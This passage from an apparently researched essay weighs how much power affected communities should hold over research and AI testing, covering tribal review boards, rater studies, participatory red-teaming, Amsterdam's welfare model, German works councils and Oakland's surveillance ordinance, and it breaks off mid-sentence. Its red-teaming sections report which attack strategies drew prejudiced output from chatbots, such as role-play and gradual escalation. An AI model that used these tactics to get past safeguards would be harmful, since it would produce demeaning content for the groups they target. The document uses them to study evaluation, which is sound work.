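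*Impact of Participatory Health Research* (Oetzel, Wallerstein and colleagues, 2018) used the same survey to model how approval relates to outcomes across 161 projects. When a tribal government or health board approved a project, the community tended to receive a larger share of the money. Projects with a larger community share tended to involve the community more in the research, and those with more involvement tended to have better outcomes.

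The argument from local approval to better outcomes has many steps, and the evidence for the last one is the weakest. The partners rated the outcomes themselves, and only one question covered whether the community's health had improved. The same questionnaire covered how well the partners worked together, so people who enjoyed the project may have rated everything generously. The survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it cannot show whether involvement led to success or successful projects attracted more involvement. Engage for Equity's *Promising Practices of CBPR and Community Engaged Research Partnerships* (2017), a guide that draws on this survey and a later one, again links approval by local institutions to more community involvement, so that step looks fairly solid.

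### Impressions and gaps in the record

Much of the evidence that involvement improves research consists of opinions from people who took part. *Exploring the impact of engagement in mental health and substance use research* (Sheikhan, Kuluski and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 61 articles about projects that involved people with experience of these problems as advisers or fellow researchers. Forty-two reported that involvement improved the research, for instance by making it more rigorous or more relevant to the community. But only five of the 61 were quantitative studies, while 21 were reflections on a project or descriptions of how it went. The review also excluded articles that did not describe an impact, so a project where involvement made no noticeable difference was unlikely to be included.

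These opinions may be right. A researcher who has watched a patient fix a confusing questionnaire knows something useful. But researchers who have spent two years building a partnership are not neutral judges of whether it was worth the effort.

Many articles also fail to explain what the community did. Kato, Kataoka and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting Guidelines for Community-Based Participatory Research Did Not Improve the Reporting Quality*, checked 80 participatory studies of quitting smoking and found that 29% did not describe the role of participants and community co-researchers. After a reporting guideline came out in 2010, reporting improved significantly on only one of its 13 checklist items, the use of diagrams. Woodbury and colleagues searched 178 articles on research in Native communities for answers to a long list of questions about community engagement, and 40% of the answers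 were missing.

These gaps make binding authority especially hard to study. *Community Protections in American Indian and Alaska Native Participatory Research* (Beans, Saunkeah and colleagues, 2019) searched the same 178 articles for six features, including community decision-making power and tribal regulation of the project. Only 23 articles described all six. Some of the other projects may have had all six too, but a reviewer comparing binding authority with consultation alone cannot tell which.

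### What the power to refuse can change

Individual cases show more clearly how control might improve a study. In one that Woodbury and colleagues describe, the Cherokee Nation's review board rejected a research proposal, then worked with the investigator to find questions that suited the community better. An advisory panel could have suggested the same questions, but the investigator could have kept the original ones.

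*Navigating University Openness in Research Policy Inconsistent with Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Wick, Erickson and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed example, told from the researchers' side. It describes a University of Minnesota doctoral study of what people around Duluth value in their lakes and rivers. The study area included the reservation of an Ojibwe band, so the band's review board had to approve the study. The board asked the team to have Indigenous advisers check the survey and recruitment materials, and the team brought together five Ojibwe representatives.

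The researchers believe that the advisers' comments made the questions more culturally sensitive and the data more reliable. They also think the board's approval probably helped recruitment, because people could see that the band was overseeing the work. These are also impressions, but they come with a believable explanation of how the study got better.

The same university had a longer dispute with Ojibwe governments over wild rice, which is sacred to the Ojibwe. The university had bred domesticated varieties and mapped the plant's genome without consulting the tribes. In 2003 Minnesota's Ojibwe governments called for a moratorium on the breeding programme. Wild rice genetics research was still going on about two decades later, when Wick and colleagues wrote. Unlike the survey, which needed the band's approval, the rice research did not require any tribe's consent.

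### The right to deny publication

A board that can refuse publication can also hide findings it dislikes. Suppose a tribal health department runs a diabetes course, and of four equally good studies, one finds that the course works and three find that it doesn't. If the board approves only the favourable study, readers will have no way to know about the other three, and a neighbouring nation may spend money on a course that probably doesn't work.

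The evidence on tribal boards has the same problem. Review committees at Southcentral Foundation and the Chickasaw Nation approved the article by Beans and colleagues before publication, though there is no sign that they changed its conclusions. Many other articles on research in Native communities have presumably gone through similar checks, so a review of published work cannot measure how much research the checks keep from being published.

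In the Duluth study, the band's policy on publication conflicted with the university's. The band's policy lets it deny publication of research it considers "harmful, or potentially harmful" to individuals, tribal communities, its resources or the tribe. Because the test is harm rather than accuracy, the band could in principle block a true finding. The university's policy forbade it to accept restrictions on publishing its research.

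The team submitted its plan on 30 August 2021, and the band's review board approved a revised version that autumn. The two sides still needed a data agreement. Under the band's template, the band would own all data from respondents who identified as Native American, and researchers would need its approval before publishing. The university's lawyers objected. In January 2022 the team proposed joint ownership, with the band alone owning any traditional knowledge that came up in interviews. The university would consider the band's suggestions in good faith but keep "final authority" over publications, an arrangement that counts as consultation in Arnstein's terms.

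The band's review board argued for accepting the offer because the research could benefit the band, but the Reservation Business Committee, the band's main governing body, refused. The university's vice president for research eventually waived the openness policy for this study and signed the band's template. Final approval came 11.5 months after the first submission, which is a long wait for a doctoral student.

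Wick and colleagues put much of the blame on the university, whose policy made no allowance for tribal sovereignty. They report no article that the band blocked, and they think it unlikely that the band would stop all publication from such a harmless survey. The case therefore documents a dispute over the right to refuse, not suppression. A standing exception for tribes in the university's policy could have prevented much of the delay.

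Wick and colleagues say the openness policy exists to stop companies that pay for research from controlling what researchers publish. They point out that tribes rarely fund university research, so this concern does not generally apply to them. That only partly answers the objection, because a government may want to suppress an embarrassing finding whether or not it paid for the study.

Tribal boards' stronger reply is that publication can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Beans and colleagues describe an Alaska Native community that in 1979 sought researchers' help with its concerns about alcohol. Although the project was collaborative, a national media outlet published findings that stigmatised the community without its approval. Once the findings were public, nobody could take them back, as with the Havasupai blood studies.

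This is a good argument for letting a community review an article before publication, but a weaker one for an unlimited veto, because milder remedies would often be enough. Researchers could correct a misleading interpretation, leave out the community's name, or print the board's objections next to the finding. These remedies have limits. In a nation of 650 people, for instance, readers might still be able to identify the community without its name.

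The boards can also point out that an unrestricted study may not be an option. In Duluth, the band would not negotiate over ownership, so the university had to accept its terms or drop the part of the study that involved the band. A veto that a community never uses may hinder research less than a refusal to take part. That comparison changes if the community uses its veto often, and nobody has published a count of how often boards use theirs.

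### From health research to AI tests

Only some of these effects could plausibly carry over to AI. The *d* of 0.33 measures how much health programmes changed people's behaviour, so it should not be used to estimate how much community control would improve an AI test.

Community control more plausibly improves the relevance of research. Oetzel and colleagues (2018) describe a cancer-screening project in San Francisco's Chinatown in which Chinese-speaking team members reviewed every picture and phrase in the teaching materials. For patients who held a common belief about colon cancer, the flip chart included praise for looking after their health and a suggestion to combine Chinese and Western approaches, rather than a statement that they were wrong. A similar group at the tribal clinic could rewrite the chatbot's test questions to match the way elders describe their symptoms.

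Community approval might also help recruitment, because patients may be more willing to share their conversations with the chatbot if their own nation controls what happens to the records. This would make no difference to a benchmark that needs no volunteers.

Local knowledge could also help researchers interpret results. A doctor elsewhere might give full marks to a chatbot that tells a patient to see a specialist tomorrow, but a nurse at the patient's clinic would know that the nearest specialist is four hours away and has no appointments until March.

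A developer could get all of these benefits by asking for advice and taking it. Binding authority would matter when the developer preferred not to, as the investigator might have in the Cherokee case. But that investigator needed the Cherokee Nation's permission. A developer can test a model at its own offices without a community's permission, so its position is closer to the university's in the wild rice case.

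A veto over published test results would need a separate justification, because the argument from group harm depends on whom a finding describes. A finding that the chatbot misses three dosing errors in every hundred describes a product. It doesn't stigmatise patients, and every other clinic using the same model would want to know about it. If the council had approved the chatbot, it might still prefer to keep the finding quiet, and the developer would probably be glad to agree. The university's openness policy was meant to guard against the influence of companies with money at stake in the results.

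Other findings would describe the patients. Evaluators might report, for example, that people at this clinic ask about alcohol withdrawal twice as often as people elsewhere, which would be uncomfortably similar to the Alaska study. The nation has a strong case for controlling those conversations and any claims about its citizens that researchers draw from them. It could control both and still let evaluators publish the model's error rates.

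Some results would fall into both categories. Suppose the chatbot makes more mistakes when patients write in the local dialect. The finding is partly about how these patients write, and a careless headline could make them sound like the problem, so a board could reasonably insist on a say in the wording. But if the board could block the result altogether, people at other clinics who write the same way would never get the warning.

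## Do affected people find AI failures that other testers miss?

Affected people sometimes find AI failures that other testers miss. They seem better than outsiders at recognising some kinds of harm to their own group, but there is less evidence that they are better at provoking a model into causing it. This evidence comes from tests of AI models, so it is more directly relevant to the clinic's chatbot than the health research is.

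### What counts as a harmful answer

Suppose the chatbot asks every patient who reports a headache how much they drink. A doctor might think this sensible, but a patient who has heard the question from every nurse since she was fifteen might find it demeaning, particularly if she has just said she doesn't drink. The chatbot passes a test that counts only insults and slurs as demeaning, but the same answers fail if the test also counts treating someone as a stereotype.

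*Position* (2025), a paper on AI evaluation as a problem of social science measurement, uses text that demeans social groups as its running example. It recommends that evaluators publish their exact definition, how they measured it and how they checked that the measurement was valid. Evaluators can check whether a new measure gives similar results to an established measure of the same thing, and different results from measures of other things. A score that rises with every swear word, for example, may only be counting swear words. Evaluators can also check the scores against something they already know, such as that demeaning text is a common source of user complaints.

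These checks can expose a bad test, but they don't settle which definition to use. A panel of doctors and a panel of patients could each write a sound test for demeaning answers and still disagree about the headache question. Checking against complaints also depends on who complains. If offended patients stop using the chatbot instead of complaining, the developer's records will show no problem.

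The makers of red-teaming datasets define failure differently. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate these datasets and compared four well-known ones. HH-RLHF relies on human raters' preferences between answers. AdvBench counts violations of a model's safety rules, BeaverTails identifies unsafe answers that get past a model's safeguards, and HarmBench uses a standard list of categories such as violence, hate and self-harm. The headache question would probably pass AdvBench, BeaverTails and HarmBench, but under HH-RLHF the result would depend on who the raters were.

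*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) points to simpler faults in some widely used benchmarks, such as typos, missing words and comparisons between groups that are not comparable. A careful editor could fix most of these without consulting anyone affected.

### Members and outsiders as judges

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) directly compared group members with outsiders. The team, from Google and Google DeepMind, recruited 313 people in the United States to test an unnamed commercial chatbot. Of these, 225 held 8,360 conversations in which they tried to make the chatbot break its safety rules, and 286 rated the results. Many did both jobs, but never on the same conversation.

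Some attackers were told to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, which the researchers defined by race, gender or both. Members of that group usually rated these conversations, but the researchers also gave some to outsiders. Members said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule in 45% of cases, and outsiders in 39%. (The paper's main text gives 30% for outsiders, but its tables contradict that figure.) Most of the difference came from hate speech, where the rates were 50% and 41%. For stereotypes they were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

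Only 17% of these conversations had both member and outsider raters, so the comparison is mostly between members' views of some conversations and outsiders' views of others. Part of the gap could reflect differences between the conversations.

The raters' written explanations suggest that members and outsiders noticed different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when a user said something prejudiced and the chatbot did not challenge it, and they also seemed more willing to excuse a conversation because the chatbot had added a disclaimer.

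Group members were no better than outsiders at attacking the chatbot. The researchers had expected members to know the stereotypes about their own group better, so they split the attacks on each group evenly between members and outsiders. Members got the chatbot to break the intended rule 26% of the time and outsiders 29%, which is not a significant difference. Members' attacks may still have been closer to what real bigots would type, which a success rate doesn't measure.

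The study provides almost no evidence about the tribal clinic's patients. About eight of the 313 participants identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, and the attackers' instructions covered only Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people.

### What a majority vote hides

Even when members do recognise more harm, the usual way of combining ratings can erase their view. As an invented example, suppose 60% of a group's members and 20% of everyone else would recognise a certain answer as harmful. A developer draws five raters at random from a pool in which 5% of people belong to the group, and flags the answer if at least three of them object. The chance that any one rater objects is

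$$p = 0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.22$$

and the chance that at least three of the five object is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{5-k} \approx 0.07$$

So the panel flags the answer about 7% of the time. If all five raters belong to the group, *p* is 0.6 and the panel flags it about 68% of the time.

Hiring more raters from the same pool makes the problem worse, because a larger panel reflects the pool's majority opinion more faithfully. A majority of 25 raters would flag the answer about once in a thousand times. It helps more to change the rule so that one objection out of five is enough to trigger a closer look. The mixed panel then catches the answer 71% of the time, but the rule also produces many false alarms. An answer that only one person in ten dislikes would get a closer look 41% of the time.

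The gap between 60% and 20% is much wider than the one Weidinger and colleagues measured for hate speech, which was between 50% and 41%. At their rates, if every conversation were equally bad, a majority of the mixed panel would flag 34% of conversations, and a majority of the members' panel would flag 50%.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to see the disagreement that a majority vote hides. They recruited 123 Americans of varied race, age and gender to each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings, while most projects collect three to five. Google's in-house safety experts also rated the conversations.

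The experts and the crowd's majority disagreed about 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the crowd's majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. So a diverse crowd does not automatically catch more failures than professionals do. But the experts also write the guidelines for raters, so they may count policy breaches that bother nobody else. And a third of the crowd's individual ratings were "unsafe", so many of its "safe" verdicts probably had a sizeable minority against them. The raters judged every conversation, whichever group it concerned, so the study does not compare experts with the people most affected.

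*SimBench* (2025) later included a companion set to this data, with 990 conversations rated by people from India and the United States, in a test of how well language models can simulate people's answers. If developers replaced raters with such simulations, they would be relying on a model's predictions of what affected people think of models.

### Disagreement among the people affected

Outsiders sometimes see harm where members of the affected group don't. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared members' and outsiders' ratings of toxic language. Outsiders gave lower ratings than members to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women.

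This second kind of error also hurts the group, because a filter that follows outsiders' judgement may delete the group's own jokes or its friendly use of an old slur. Suppose the earlier example is reversed, so that 60% of outsiders but only 20% of members object to a remark. A majority vote of five raters from the mixed pool would flag it about 65% of the time, compared with about 6% for five members. Members' ratings can therefore make a test more accurate whether outsiders flag too little or too much.

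A rater's identity also may not affect their judgments in the obvious way. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did. After excluding sexual and gender-related images, the researchers concluded that women's higher ratings were not driven by seeing their own identity depicted. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that raters' traits interact with the subject matter. For instance, race, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected how much weight people gave to harm to children. A developer that includes one person from each group will miss much of this variation.

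Members also disagree with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that communities have reclaimed, argues that comparing insiders with outsiders flattens the differences among insiders. In *DisaBench* (2026), an evaluation of harm to disabled people, pairs of disabled raters judged 525 exchanges with language models and disagreed about 143 (27%). Their average kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.31. Agreement was lowest on pity (0.09) and erasure (0.18), which are arguably the harms where personal experience should help most. Each rater gave the highest harm ratings to categories close to their own disability.

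A fifth rater settled the 143 disputed exchanges and judged 57 of them harmful. The original pairs had agreed on about 67 harmful exchanges, so nearly half of the final 124 depended on one person's judgement.

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) focuses on cases where experience should matter most. Its test items sound like ordinary policy or cultural commentary and contain no slurs, but a member of the group they target would plausibly read them differently. This is a good way to study how experience changes a reading, but it can't show how often such cases come up, because the researchers chose items likely to be read differently.

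### A test built from a survey

Affected people can also decide what a test covers. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 LGBTQ+ adults about stereotypes that had harmed them. The researchers turned the most common themes in the answers into 182 phrases, then combined these with names, pronouns and sentence patterns to make 45,540 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person or group and the other applies it to a straight or cisgender one.

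The score is the percentage of pairs in which a model rates the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person as more likely, so a neutral model would score 50. The 20 models averaged 66.5, with scores from about 56 to 80. On average, they favoured the anti-LGBTQ+ sentence about twice as often as the alternative. These models are now old, and even the largest was small by 2023 standards, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

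Felkner and colleagues then trained 16 of the models further on either news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or tweets about them. The average score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. They take this as evidence that a community's own words are especially useful. That may be right, but they found the tweets by searching for hashtags and bill numbers, so outsiders may have written some of them, and tweets differ from news in many other ways.

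The survey gave LGBTQ+ people real influence over what the benchmark tested, though the researchers kept control of the wording and scoring. Young, English-speaking Americans dominated the sample, while older people and Black, Hispanic and Native American people were underrepresented. The researchers also didn't ask straight people to write a competing list, so we don't know how many of the 182 phrases an outsider would have left out.

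### Attacks drawn from experience

People who test models for a living may have little in common with the people those models harm. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China. Their average age was 26, only two were women, and more than half had less than a year's experience. One problem they described was that subtle risks to vulnerable users go unnoticed until after a product is released.

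In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) had targets of a specific prejudice do the red-teaming. In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, and employers, acquaintances and even prospective in-laws may look down on people who attended one. Twenty students and graduates of these universities each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to produce content prejudiced against them.

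The participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous. The researchers supplied general templates, and participants filled them with situations from their own lives, such as job interviews, family meals and blind dates. One participant, a private tutor, had heard that parents in a certain area wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and built an attack around such a parent. Role-play was the most common strategy and worked in 26 of 37 attempts. Gradually making the conversation harsher worked in all nine attempts. Participants said that remembering how past insults had felt helped them choose the next question.

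Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. Sometimes a chatbot described discrimination accurately but treated it as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it through personal effort. Participants consistently called this harmful. This is probably the study's best example of a failure that experience helps to reveal. But no outsiders tried the same task, and the participants judged their own success, so the study can't establish that outsiders would have missed it.

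The work left participants much more distressed (*d* = 1.08) and with much stronger negative feelings (*d* = 1.00), according to questionnaires they filled in before and after the session. This *d* divides the average change by the spread of individual changes, so it is not comparable with the *d* for health programmes. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against them (*d* = 0.71), and their regard for their group fell (*d* = 0.47). Their personal self-esteem did not change significantly.

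Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Some described a pounding heart, shame or a feeling that their future would not go well. Several began to wonder whether the chatbot was right, because they took its answers to be society's hidden opinion.

In interviews, though, most participants were glad they had taken part, and fourteen said that 45 minutes was too short. Participants described pride in a successful attack, a more sceptical attitude to AI and a sense that they were protecting others like them. One said that the session had been hurtful but that such wounds had to accumulate if AI was to become more ethical. The empowerment is harder to weigh than the distress because the evidence for it comes from interviews right after the session. Nobody checked whether either lasted. Without a control group, we can't tell how much of the distress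 came from seeing one's own group insulted and how much from reading hateful text of any kind.

A community that supplies testers would have to decide how much of this work to ask of its members. Kim and colleagues paid participants in full even if they stopped early, watched for signs of distress, and offered a meditation break and free counselling. They suggest also rewarding testers for recording safe answers, so that testers can succeed without eliciting insults. They turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, which was surely right. But the people whom discrimination has hurt most may know a good deal about it, and a responsible test will often have to exclude them.

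### Public red-teaming events

Other projects have opened testing to larger groups. In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas spent three days attacking eight models from leading developers. Adversarial Nibbler, which began in July 2023, invited the public to find harmful output from image generators. In January 2024, the AI Democracy Project had experts test how five models handled questions about elections.

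At a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants looked for AI failures and also explored how AI might be useful in areas that mattered to Black residents. The organisers called this purple-teaming, a mixture of red-teaming, which attacks a system, and blue-teaming, which defends it.

The failures a crowd finds depend heavily on what the organisers ask for. Weidinger and colleagues used software to group conversations from DEF CON and from their own study by topic. About 7% of the DEF CON sample fell into groups about racism, demographic hate or bias, compared with about half of their own. DEF CON's visitors spent more time on passwords, personal data and mathematics. Different instructions might have changed that, but a larger crowd probably would not have.

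There is little public information about what developers changed after these events. One documented use of the DEF CON conversations is the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, but that was research, not a repair. Part of the difficulty is that public feedback can serve two purposes with different requirements. A developer using it to improve a system wants many examples in a standard format and may prefer to keep them private until it has fixed the problem. The public may use it for oversight, to decide whether the developer is acting responsibly and whether a system belongs in a clinic or school at all, which requires published results and a chance to argue about them.

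Suppose 40 patients test the clinic's chatbot and find that it confuses two heart drugs with similar names. If the developer corrects the error without telling anyone, patients are safer, but the council never learns that the chatbot had been giving the wrong advice. If the patients publish the finding and the developer ignores it, the council can at least stop using the chatbot. Singh and colleagues add that public events teach participants how models fail. This has some value even if the developer does nothing, as long as nobody assumes the model has been fixed.

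### Failures in everyday use

In Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, red-teamers of every kind differed most strikingly from ordinary users. The researchers included conversations that users of a commercial model had flagged because something went wrong. About 30% of these fell into a group concerned with advice and recommendations, compared with about 1% of the researchers' own red-teaming conversations and less than 1% of those from DEF CON and from an earlier Anthropic project. Some of the flagged advice may have been useless rather than harmful, and the grouping partly reflects writing style. Still, people who use a model for their own purposes seem to run into problems that people trying to break it rarely look for.

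This suggests that the clinic should read complaints and real conversations as well as hold test days. Schwartz and colleagues recommend pairing red-teaming, which finds possible failures, with field testing, which measures how often they happen in regular use. If a patient can get a dangerous answer after 20 minutes of trying, the clinic still needs to know whether one patient in ten or one in a million gets such an answer.

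Some failures are invisible even to the people they hurt. If a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose for a blood thinner, the patient may have no way to know, while a pharmacist would spot the error at once. The chatbot might also ask about drinking twice as often when patients give an address on a reservation. Each patient sees only their own conversation, so someone would have to compare thousands of conversations to find the pattern. People also can't learn from daily life whether a model could help make a biological weapon.

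Affected people therefore add to what outside experts and automated tests find, but it's hard to say how much. None of the studies here compared all three on the same model, with the same time and definition of harm, and counted the failures that only one of them found.

As with the health research, better results alone do not show that a veto is needed. In Weidinger and colleagues' study, the company benefited from members' judgement while keeping control of the rules, the model and its release.

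The disputed cases are a better argument for giving a community some power. In *DisaBench*, one person's judgement decided nearly half of the harmful verdicts, so whoever appoints that person has a lot of influence over the result. It seems reasonable to let disabled people appoint that person, or to let the clinic's patients decide whether the headache question is demeaning. They would then have authority over what counts as a failure in the test, but not over the model's release.

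## What power over AI systems do affected people already hold?

The people an AI system affects can usually do no more than comment on it. A few groups can do more. German workers, some city councils and Native nations can stop an organisation from using a system, and a Māori broadcaster decides who may train models on its recordings. These cases involve AI or closely related software, but most are about whether to use a system rather than how to test it.

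### Consultation is the usual arrangement

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) examined 80 research papers that reported designing an AI system with participatory methods, and drew on interviews with 12 of the researchers. All 80 projects let people influence the user interface, such as how the system explained its answers. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as the information it used or the score at which it made a decision. Eight involved them in shaping what the system was for, and none let them conclude that AI was the wrong tool.

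The contact was also brief. Sixty-eight projects asked people about their preferences or values, and 57 of those asked only once. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. One researcher admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought that was better than nothing. Several researchers had wanted to do more, but faced deadlines, limited funding and targets set by senior managers.

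The finding that nobody could rule out AI partly reflects how the papers were chosen. If residents had persuaded a team to drop its model, the team would probably not have published a paper on AI design. The papers also cover design rather than evaluation, so they don't show how often communities help test a finished system.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and classed 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. People took part in evaluation in 57 of the projects and in training the model in 16. The catalogue included only projects that documented a way for people to influence decisions, which excluded much of what Delgado and colleagues counted, so the two sets of figures don't show that participation became stronger between 2023 and 2026. Leading its own project also gives a community no particular power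 over anybody else's. Just three of the 131 projects were co-governance, and six were participatory audits. *The Right to AI* (2025), which looked at nine projects, likewise found that many shared knowledge rather than power.

Consultation can also make a decision look more democratic than it was. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls this "participation-washing". It gives the example of cities that require a public workshop before granting a building permit, where the experts may hold the workshop and then ignore what people said. The paper contrasts this with lasting partnerships. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) describes the idea as communities helping to determine whether a model should be built at all.

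Sloane and colleagues also argue that consultation loses value as a product spreads, because advice from one place may not suit the next. This is a particular problem for general-purpose models. A developer could consult 50 patients in Boston and then describe its chatbot to the tribal clinic as "designed with patients". The paper is an argument illustrated with examples, so we can't learn from it how often consultation is a cover. Organisers sometimes change a system because of advice they were free to ignore.

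### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam's welfare office decides which applications for benefits to investigate. Investigations can delay money that people badly need, and by the city's own figures more than half find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would pick the cases in place of a caseworker. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had applied before. An enforcement employee then checked the model's choice, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register.

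Dutch welfare law requires cities to involve benefit recipients in welfare policy but lets each city decide how. Amsterdam had a Participation Council of up to 15 recipients and advocates, which could advise the city even when not asked. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. After two more meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that putting everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to treating age as a sign of possible fraud.

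The city removed age and some other variables, then carried on. When it tested the model in May 2022, it found that applicants with a non-Western nationality were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. In training, the team then gave less weight to past cases where non-Western applicants had made serious errors, and more weight to similar cases with Western applicants. This closed the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and in April 2023 the city began using the model on real applications.

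Accounts of the pilot differ. The city's version, published on openresearch.amsterdam, reports fewer false alarms than under the old method and an inconclusive test for bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that some biases remained, including one against women. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher the city had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. The responsible alderman stopped it that month because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024, by which time the city had discontinued the Participation Council.

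In its account, the city credits citizens with a "crucial role", and they did get variables removed. But the Participation Council had asked for the project to end, and the city revised the model instead. An alderman ended the project 20 months later. If the council's advice had been binding, no applicant would have gone through the pilot.

A veto in March 2022 would also have had a downside, because the caseworkers would have kept choosing cases as before and the city might never have checked them for bias. It ran that check while preparing the model, and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Paul de Koning, the manager of the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have accepted Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right about the group's mood, but the objection about the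 3% did not depend on the model's accuracy, so a fairer version would not have answered it.

Dutch citizens have used the courts to stop a government algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (2020) describes the case against SyRI, a secret national system that had cross-referenced people's data since 2014 to look for welfare fraud. In 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The ruling bound the state, but SyRI had existed for about six years by then, and a court can only act on a breach of the law. It could not have stopped SyRI just because benefit recipients thought it was a bad idea.

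### German works councils

German employees have the power of refusal that Amsterdam's benefit recipients lacked. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the consent of the employees' elected works council before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. As LexBlog explains, this right of co-determination goes further than a right to be informed and consulted.

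A works council can stop an employer from acting alone, but it can't block a decision indefinitely. If the two sides can't agree, either can go to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the board's decision replaces the missing agreement. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of human resources, therefore slightly overstates this power when it calls it "a veto, not just a voice". In Arnstein's terms the arrangement is a partnership, because neither side can abandon the talks and act alone.

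The rule applies widely because the technology only has to be capable of monitoring people. GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) observes that almost every IT system collects data that someone could link to a particular person, and that negotiations typically take months and delay new technology. GÖRG is a commercial law firm, and employers have a reason to stress the delay, but works councils would have little bargaining power if their refusal delayed nothing. The CHRO Association reports that staff accept AI more readily when works councils help to introduce it, and advises employers to involve the councils early.

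In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court held that a works council had no right to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT in a web browser through their own private accounts. Freshfields explains that the employer received no data on who used the chatbot, when or why, so it could not monitor anyone. OpenAI might have kept such records, but that made no difference. If the employer had bought company accounts that showed managers each person's use, the works council would have had a much better case.

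GÖRG also reports that a regional court in Hesse excluded data protection, the usual subject of dispute between employers and works councils, from mandatory co-determination. Some workers have no works council. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* (2025) explains that companies managing workers through an app often lack the separate local business unit that an election requires. The workers whose shifts and jobs an algorithm assigns may therefore be among those least able to use this power.

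Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers to check each system separately, since not every AI tool triggers every right. If the clinic's chatbot were used in a German hospital, passing difficult questions to nurses and recording how quickly each nurse replied, the works council could refuse its consent until the hospital promised never to use those times in appraisals. The council could not use the rule on staff monitoring to object that the chatbot gets doses wrong. The employer must also pay for an expert when the council has to assess AI. The law gives patients no part in the negotiation.

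### Police technology in Oakland

Some American cities have ordinances that give residents a formal role in regulating surveillance technology. Oakland, California, adopted its ordinance in 2018 and set up a Privacy Advisory Commission. The Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) sets out the procedure.

When the police want a new camera system, they first write a policy for its use and a report on its likely impact (including any bias), its cost, the alternatives and how it has performed elsewhere. The commission reviews both documents in public and recommends that the elected council adopt, change or reject the policy. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the police can go to the council without one. The council must consider any recommendation, but it makes the decision. To approve the system, it has to find that the benefits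 outweigh the costs, that the proposal protects civil rights, and that no cheaper or less harmful alternative would work as well.

The council also reviews its approval every year. The police report how they used the technology, whom they shared data with, what residents complained about and whether the technology helped to reduce crime. The commission advises the council again, and if the council reverses its earlier finding, the city must stop using the technology. People can also enforce the ordinance in court. Anyone subjected to surveillance that breaks the rules can claim at least $1,000 or $100 for each day of the violation, whichever is greater.

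The 2021 amendments completely banned city staff from using biometric surveillance (which includes face recognition) and software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. This is probably the clearest case of a public body refusing a whole class of AI in advance. The ban applies regardless of which company makes the software or how well it scores on a test.

The commission's own advice is not binding, as a dispute over licence-plate cameras showed. These cameras use image recognition to log passing cars. In October 2025 the commission voted 4–2 against a police plan for a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, covering 290 existing cameras, 40 new ones that can turn and zoom, and links to privately owned cameras. Opponents feared that federal agencies would use the data to find immigrants, or people who had come to California for abortions. A city council committee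 then split 2–2.

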